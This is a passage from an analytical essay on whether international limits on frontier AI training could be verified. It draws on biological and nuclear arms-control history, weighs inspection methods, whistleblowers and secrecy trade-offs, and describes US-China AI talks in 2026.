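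Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown against companies with a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with one million chips of the speed used in the earlier examples, that error could allow hidden training on up to 60,000 chips, or 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The method could therefore show that a company had moved most of its effort away from training, but not that it had stopped training altogether.

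The categories would cause as much argument as the totals. Suppose an engineer finds a way to train models at half the cost. The company can use the discovery to save money on a small model for customers or to build a more capable one, and the experiment looks the same in the database either way. Research into how models reason may make them safer and also show how to improve them. Dean and Larsen devote a supplement to where to draw the line between categories.

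This raises the same problem as the BWC's purpose test. As with the Pentagon's germ factory in Nevada, inspectors could not determine from the equipment and records what the work was for. A list of forbidden topics would give them a clearer standard, but researchers would soon work on topics that weren't on the list.

### What staff could tell inspectors

Staff know things that a database cannot record, such as why a team ran an experiment and whether a manager told them to describe it as something else. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work and could support claims about models, development practices and chip production.

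Interviews would be most useful alongside records. An inspector could ask three engineers separately what a job was for, then compare their answers with the database and the code. Anyone inventing a project would also have to invent a consistent history for it, including failed experiments and arguments about what to try next. But officials in Iraq rehearsed their answers, and UNMOVIC struggled to interview scientists without minders. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors the right to interview people privately, preferably in another country, and to protect the families of those who talk.

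The value of whistleblowers depends heavily on the size of the team. Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 such people, the chance of at least one report that year is about 95 per cent. With 10, it is under 10 per cent. So a company would have trouble hiding a large training project from inspectors but might well hide a small research group.

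In a closed state, the chance that any one person will expose a secret programme may be tiny, and people who fear the same punishment do not decide independently whether to speak out. If even one in 10,000 of Biopreparat's roughly 30,000 staff had defected each year, the West would have gained about three defectors annually. Instead, it waited 16 years for Vladimir Pasechnik, although few of the staff knew enough to expose the programme. Whistleblowers would probably be more useful against a Californian company than against a secret government laboratory. Inspectors would also need to check whistleblowers' claims, because an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge.

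### How closely this resembles biology

AI seems to resemble biology most closely when the limits apply to models and research. A few people can have an important idea, nobody can make them forget it, and anyone with a model's weights can copy or delete them in secret. The resemblance is strong for knowledge and finished models, but much weaker for making a new frontier model.

A developer that obeys a limit on training could keep improving its algorithms, much as Iraq kept its specialists in practice at Al Hakam. Larsen and colleagues warn that this unused progress would build up. A company that left the agreement could then catch up very quickly, and a thief could pass the methods to someone who had never joined. They would therefore also limit research on pre-training algorithms, but inspectors would again face the difficulty of verifying research.

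A small team would still need many chips to develop some of these ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. One chip could run the small test in about three days, while the large one would occupy 10,000 chips for a month. Researchers with a few dozen chips might invent the design but never learn how much it helps at large scale, though they could guess from medium-sized tests.

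As long as frontier AI research needs thousands of chips, inspectors can limit much of it without reading researchers' notes. Biology has no similar requirement, since a single room of ordinary equipment may be enough. The advantage for AI inspectors shrinks as algorithms improve and chips get faster.

Once a model exists, the advantage is mostly gone. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. About 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips have enough memory to hold it, and they use less than 20 kilowatts. A state could run one copy in an ordinary office. But it would need a large data centre to run the thousands of copies that could do the work of a research institute, so tracking chips would still limit how it could use the model.

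Deleting the model under supervision would prove little, because inspectors can watch someone shred a drive but cannot establish that it held the only copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring that building closely. The security would have to be in place before training began, because a single copy made before the building was secured would defeat it.

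## Whether rival states would accept AI inspections and act on the results

A government that admits foreign inspectors to its data centres can show that it is keeping an agreement, but the inspectors may also learn how its best laboratories work and how much computing power it could mobilise in a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. Daley, who applies their argument to AI, writes that the problem is worst when a state cannot learn enough from its own satellites and spies, and when forbidden and permitted work share a building. Both conditions would hold at many large data centres.

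An inspection agreement is possible only if the host will tolerate at least as much access as inspectors need to be confident of catching a serious violation. Inspectors need little access to verify missiles in silos, because satellites can do most of the monitoring. Biological inspections require much more access, and hosts will tolerate little because they fear for their secrets. The United States cited biodefence and commercial secrets when it rejected the BWC protocol in 2001. Technical work on AI verification often leaves out how much access hosts would tolerate. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, covers only technical feasibility and does not assess commercial or sovereignty objections.

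### Would AI fall into the "dead zone"?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If integration is high, an inspector who checks one use learns about many others. For instance, an inspector who visits a civilian drone factory also learns how many military drones the country could build.

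They applied this grid to 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some moved across the grid over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with various checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Wide use | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970: no new agreements |

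Vaynman and Volpe place a technology in the "dead zone" when inspectors need a lot of access and granting it is most risky for the host. They put biology there from 1953, when the revolution in molecular biology began to spread biotechnology through the civilian economy. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement on any of the five technologies in the dead zone, and it has no verification.

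Chemical weapons do not fit the theory well. Vaynman and Volpe rate chemistry the same as biology after 1953, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, narrow military use and wide civilian use. Yet they place it outside the dead zone, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has an intrusive inspection system. They point to the narrow military role of chemical weapons, but biological weapons have an equally narrow one. Donald Mahley may have given a better explanation in 2001, when he said that the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable industrial plants. If so, what inspectors can observe may matter more than a technology's place on the grid.

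Vaynman and Volpe's grid does not include AI chips because it leaves out components, such as the microprocessor in a rocket, that cannot be weapons by themselves. They thought most of the technologies they excluded would be widely used and have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and they noted that no agreement limits these technologies. But they added that states had little to gain from such limits, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence about whether inspections could work.

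There is a good case for putting compute in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. The same chips can serve customers, analyse intercepted messages and train a military model, and an operator can switch from one use to another by loading different software. Vaynman and Volpe expected efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because any sign of military use would be hidden in code that no state would want to show.

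Their forecast, however, is about telling military AI from civilian AI. Under a compute threshold, inspectors would only have to tell very large training runs from everything else. Daley points out that a frontier training cluster is a physical industrial installation with heavy demands for power, cooling and networking. That would make compute more like warships and tanks, on which states have reached agreements by restricting what inspectors see. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, limited where inspectors could go and for how long.

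The overlap between a technology's military and civilian uses can also change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets had become visibly different, so the United States stopped demanding inspections. Governments could deliberately create a similar separation in AI by confining frontier training to a few dedicated sites and connecting all other chips through slow links. Inspectors at the dedicated sites would then see much less unrelated work.

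Peaceful and hostile uses of satellites became harder to tell apart. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The uses of AI computing could also become harder to distinguish. Baker and colleagues note that developers may increasingly run finished models to generate training data for new ones, which blurs the line between inference and training.

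Limits on compute therefore seem to lie near the edge of the dead zone, and the rules governments choose could move them into or out of it. Limits on models and research are much more clearly inside, because inspectors would have to read the code and notes that developers most want to protect.

### Showing compliance without showing the model

Managed access would work best for counting chips. An owner could switch off the screens and cover the cabling while inspectors choose racks at random and read serial numbers. The location of a data centre is sensitive too, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

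Inspections would work less well for checking what the chips compute, because inspectors would need to see code and data that the owner wants to hide. Inspections also depend on a cooperative host, as the visits to Russian sites showed. Ansari describes a four-level scale for auditing AI whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's designers considered that level not yet feasible.

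The protected chips that could test a model without exposing its weights rely on a technology called Confidential Computing. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions, and the British government's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a trial with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could break the current versions.

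A test that reports only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit of information, while a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, contains 16 trillion bits. But inspectors could learn small facts quickly. With 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, they could pick out one number from a million possibilities, such as the exact size of a training run. An agreement would therefore have to limit which questions inspectors may ask, how often they may ask them, and how long each answer may be.

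Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, can go further by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a host wants to prove to a colour-blind inspector that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. Out of the host's sight, the inspector either swaps the balls or leaves them alone, then shows them to the host, who says whether they were swapped. A host who saw no difference would guess right half the time, and would get through 20 rounds only about once in a million attempts. The inspector ends up confident that the balls differ but still does not know which is red. In principle, a developer could similarly prove that a training run stayed below 10^25 operations without disclosing its weights or data. Like a repeated sample of a declared run, though, the proof would reveal nothing about undeclared work on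 other chips.

A trusted cluster would let inspectors repeat samples of the work without taking the data away. But the operator must have kept the inputs, which may include customers' medical questions or a government's secrets. Storing the data costs about 0.01 per cent as much as processing it. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the data after perhaps a few days if nothing looks wrong, which would protect users. But the network recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose is most useful if operators keep their data for much longer, so that inspectors can check suspicions that arise later.

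An earlier comparison with nuclear weapons, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), was fairly optimistic about secrecy. It concluded that the main foreseeable obstacles to verifying large-scale training could be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators had managed. That would require inspection methods that protect secrets without unacceptable drawbacks, and an early, incomplete system that states could strengthen quickly once they wanted to. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and governments greatly strengthened them after Iraq had come close to building a bomb.

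The strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, which is encouraging, though an undetected violation would not appear in the record. But the comparison probably makes inspecting AI look easier than it is. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation. A visit to a reactor also reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces or economy, whereas a visit to a large data centre could reveal a lot about both. Baker also assumed that verification would rely heavily on monitoring features built into the chips, which still need development.

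### Better monitoring as better spying

Daley objects that better analysis makes even harmless-looking data more revealing. Even if a laboratory regularly reported only how much computation it had used, a rival could combine these reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published papers to work out how often the laboratory starts experiments and when its next model is due. Records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. The rival can also store the data and analyse them again in five years with far better AI, so a cautious host has to consider what future systems might extract.

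He expects a vicious circle. The host fears such inferences and restricts its data, which leaves inspectors less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Inspectors then need more access to meet it, which makes the host more fearful.

A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would hide the test depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces the tester would leave. During the test ban talks, opponents of a ban assumed the best conditions for cheating, while supporters emphasised the difficulty. Disputes over hidden AI training runs could easily go the same way, because someone can always propose a better way to hide one.

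The first of Daley's two main proposed remedies is "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Testers would measure how much other information leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine several sources. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole system against a hostile state.

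He would also have experts test possible ways of cheating, using assumptions the parties agree on beforehand. The tests would have disclosed funding, independent replication and stated margins of error. A panel that all the parties trust could keep the methods secret and publish the conclusions. An international group of scientists did comparable work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. AI testing would need much shorter cycles.

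The vicious circle is plausible, but Daley argues for it without measuring how strong it is. Some of the history is evidence against it. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. The inspectors at Votkinsk checked the trucks leaving the gate, so they could verify compliance without touring the factory, which is a simple form of filterability. A recorder on a data centre's outgoing cables would be roughly equivalent, although data traffic reveals much more than a closed truck.

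Filters also restrict only the inspectors, so a government can still use its own spies. Iraq used UNSCOM's ties to American intelligence to discredit the inspections. At best, an agreement can ensure that joining it doesn't make spying much easier.

### Four years in Iraq and three months for a training run

UNSCOM had binding powers over a defeated country under embargo, yet Iraq hid its biological weapons production at Al Hakam for nearly four years after the first biological inspection. In that time, a state violating AI limits could complete about 16 consecutive 90-day training runs.

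To see how much the shorter time matters, suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a violation that is under way. Over four years they are almost certain to find it. Over three months their chance is

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49 per cent

If governments need one of those three months to discuss the evidence and respond, inspectors have only two months to find it, and their chance of doing so falls to 36 per cent. Inspectors would need a 54 per cent chance of finding evidence each month to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it within three months.

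More frequent checks would help by revealing violations sooner. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of most methods rises roughly in proportion to how often they are used, so moving from quarterly to weekly checks would multiply it by about 13. They see little point in detecting a violation a few hours sooner if diplomats then take days to respond.

Detecting a prohibited training run after it has ended is much less useful than detecting it in progress, because the developer may already have copied the weights. Daley writes that a system that detects runs this late "provides information, not a warning". Stopping a 90-day run after 60 days still leaves the violator with a partly trained model.

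The comparison with Iraq is somewhat too pessimistic, because a training run is only part of a violation. Anyone building a secret data centre must first obtain thousands of chips and install power and cooling, and inspectors can look for signs of that work for months before training starts. The risk of a quick violation is greatest at a declared site, where the chips are already running, but monitoring there can be continuous. Hardware that blocks forbidden work would remove the need for a quick response, but only if the violator could not tamper with it.

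The harm from discovering a violation late depends on how much a head start is worth. If a three-month lead would soon disappear, the other side can respond by resuming its own training. But if that lead could bring lasting dominance, three months may be too long for a violation to go undetected. Daley thinks a state that expected to win the race would have no reason to accept monitoring.

### Inspections that no government has to request

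Governments are often reluctant to demand an inspection because doing so amounts to an accusation. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a proposal from Uppsala University, notes that challenge inspections go unused when the suspect has a powerful protector. Under the proposal, inspections would start automatically when monitoring shows unusual use of compute. A new international body would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, along with measurements that operators volunteer. Its inspectors would visit sites where something looked wrong and make routine visits to the most important ones.

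If unusual readings triggered inspections automatically, governments should not have to argue over each visit. Inspections would also be less insulting to an honest host, because an unusual reading does not amount to an accusation of cheating. The draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention provided for choosing sites at random for a similar reason.

The practical difficulty is setting the trigger for an inspection. If the system monitors 1,000 data centres and each honest site has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per month, inspectors would make about 120 needless visits a year. That seems manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But a 1 per cent chance per day would mean about 3,650. A host could also create harmless anomalies on purpose until the inspectors were overworked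 or agreed to a less sensitive trigger.

Automatic triggers don't guarantee that the host state will admit inspectors. They move the political decision from whether to request an inspection to how to respond if the host refuses one. The states suspected of violating AI limits are also likely to be great powers, which don't need another state to protect them. And the triggers rely on electricity and cloud data, the kind of information Daley expects a rival to search for secrets.

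The Uppsala researchers drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The data only partly support their case for an international inspectorate. Treaties among many states used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for treaties between two states, which almost always relied on the parties' own inspectors. An agreement limited to the United States and China would therefore be more likely to use the two countries' own inspectors, as at Votkinsk, than a new world body. The figures also cover only what negotiators wrote into treaties, not how well the inspections worked.

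### Who judges the evidence

An inspection will often end in doubt. Power use at a data centre may exceed the declared work by 4 per cent, or an engineer may describe a project differently from its written record. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for such cases:

1. Ask the host for an explanation.
2. Investigate the site or team more closely, for example by repeating more of its computations.
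3. Allow more intrusive methods than usual, and in the end perhaps direct inspection of the code.
4. Have the owner switch off some or all of the chips during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, so that a state cannot gain from many small violations that are each hard to prove.

A temporary shutdown stops the suspected run at that site but is expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, a 30-day pause for 100,000 chips would cost $144 million. If only one in twelve flagged sites has a violation, honest owners would lose almost $1.6 billion for every violator that inspectors stop. An agreement could compensate those owners or reserve shutdowns for cases where several independent methods indicate a violation.

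Someone must still decide when to move from one step to the next, and past treaties offer discouraging models. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the BWC with four other arrangements for nuclear technology, chemical weapons and exports. Most either leave enforcement to other bodies or require consensus, which lets an accused state block a decision.

- **Chemical weapons.** Member states suspended some of Syria's rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2021, but Russia's vetoes in the Security Council prevented a stronger response.
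- **Nuclear arms.** The United States and Russia discussed complaints in a joint commission that decided by consensus. Russia stopped admitting inspectors in 2022, and the United States formally accused it of a violation the following January.
- **Iran.** Inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018 anyway. Iran later reduced its own compliance.

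The Iranian case is the most troubling for verification, because the inspectors' findings were favourable and the agreement still broke down. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential and that its absence allowed BWC violations. The claim about violations is too strong. Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors to its military laboratories, and Iraq deceived a far more powerful inspection system for years. They also attribute the draft protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 to VEREX, though the Ad Hoc Group negotiated it.

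Referring the United States or China to the UN Security Council would be pointless because each can veto any action against itself. A joint technical body could instead establish the facts and leave each government to judge them. Daley proposes that such a body receive narrowly defined records of chip use, and that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. This would leave less to argue about in a crisis, although a determined government could still dispute the facts.

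The body would also need people who understand frontier AI. Inspectors for the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Wasil and colleagues cite a 1946 American report on nuclear energy that warned that talented people would not want jobs that were only policing. They suggest that an AI agency also do constructive research.

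Even clear evidence of a violation may not show who is responsible. A cloud company could blame its customer, and a government could blame the cloud company. Baker and colleagues propose requiring both the company and the government to report violations, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity, though that inference is fair only if they could have detected the violation.

If one state is proven to have violated the agreement, the other could impose sanctions or tighten export controls, but between equals the most credible response is to resume the forbidden training. Governments could hardly have answered Iraq by building biological weapons of their own. In AI, the threat is easy to believe because both sides want to train larger models anyway. But carrying it out would end the restraint the agreement was meant to secure. Smaller, reversible penalties, such as extra inspections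 or a temporary loss of market access, would let a government respond before taking that step.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

Neither the United States nor China is close to accepting inspections of its AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry then announced a dialogue between the two governments, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reported. When they met again in Washington in September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

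Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the September summit produced plans for a channel to handle AI incidents and for further talks in November, but no major breakthroughs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, also noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders parted without a formal AI agreement.

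The U.S. and Chinese governments use different names for the subject of their dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a Chinese statement about an "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a channel for warnings but could matter a great deal in a treaty, since "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, and BWC negotiators spent years arguing over definitions.

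In November the United States and China were also planning to exchange good practices for testing advanced models, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

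For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommended regulating how states behave rather than what they possess, and the Shenzhen agreement is close to that. Such rules need less access because other states can observe some of the results. But those states may learn of a violation only after the damage, and even then it could be hard to establish whether a person or a program chose a target.

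Chinese suspicion of American motives is another obstacle. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected more American controls on Chinese AI, according to Asia Times (2026). A chip registry would deepen that suspicion. To declare all its chips, China would have to reveal the smuggled ones, and the United States could use the list to prosecute the sellers and block further supplies. China would probably want an amnesty for existing chips before it declared them.

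The export controls also give Washington something to offer. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how buyers use their chips, governments could replace broad bans with narrower rules. China would then get chips in return for openness, much as Iraq hoped for relief from the embargo. But China makes more of its own chips each year, so the offer is likely to lose value.

An alert channel could be a modest start on the early, incomplete system that Baker recommended. But he wanted that system to have authority that states could expand, and an alert channel gives no one the right to check anything, so each government learns only what the other chooses to report.
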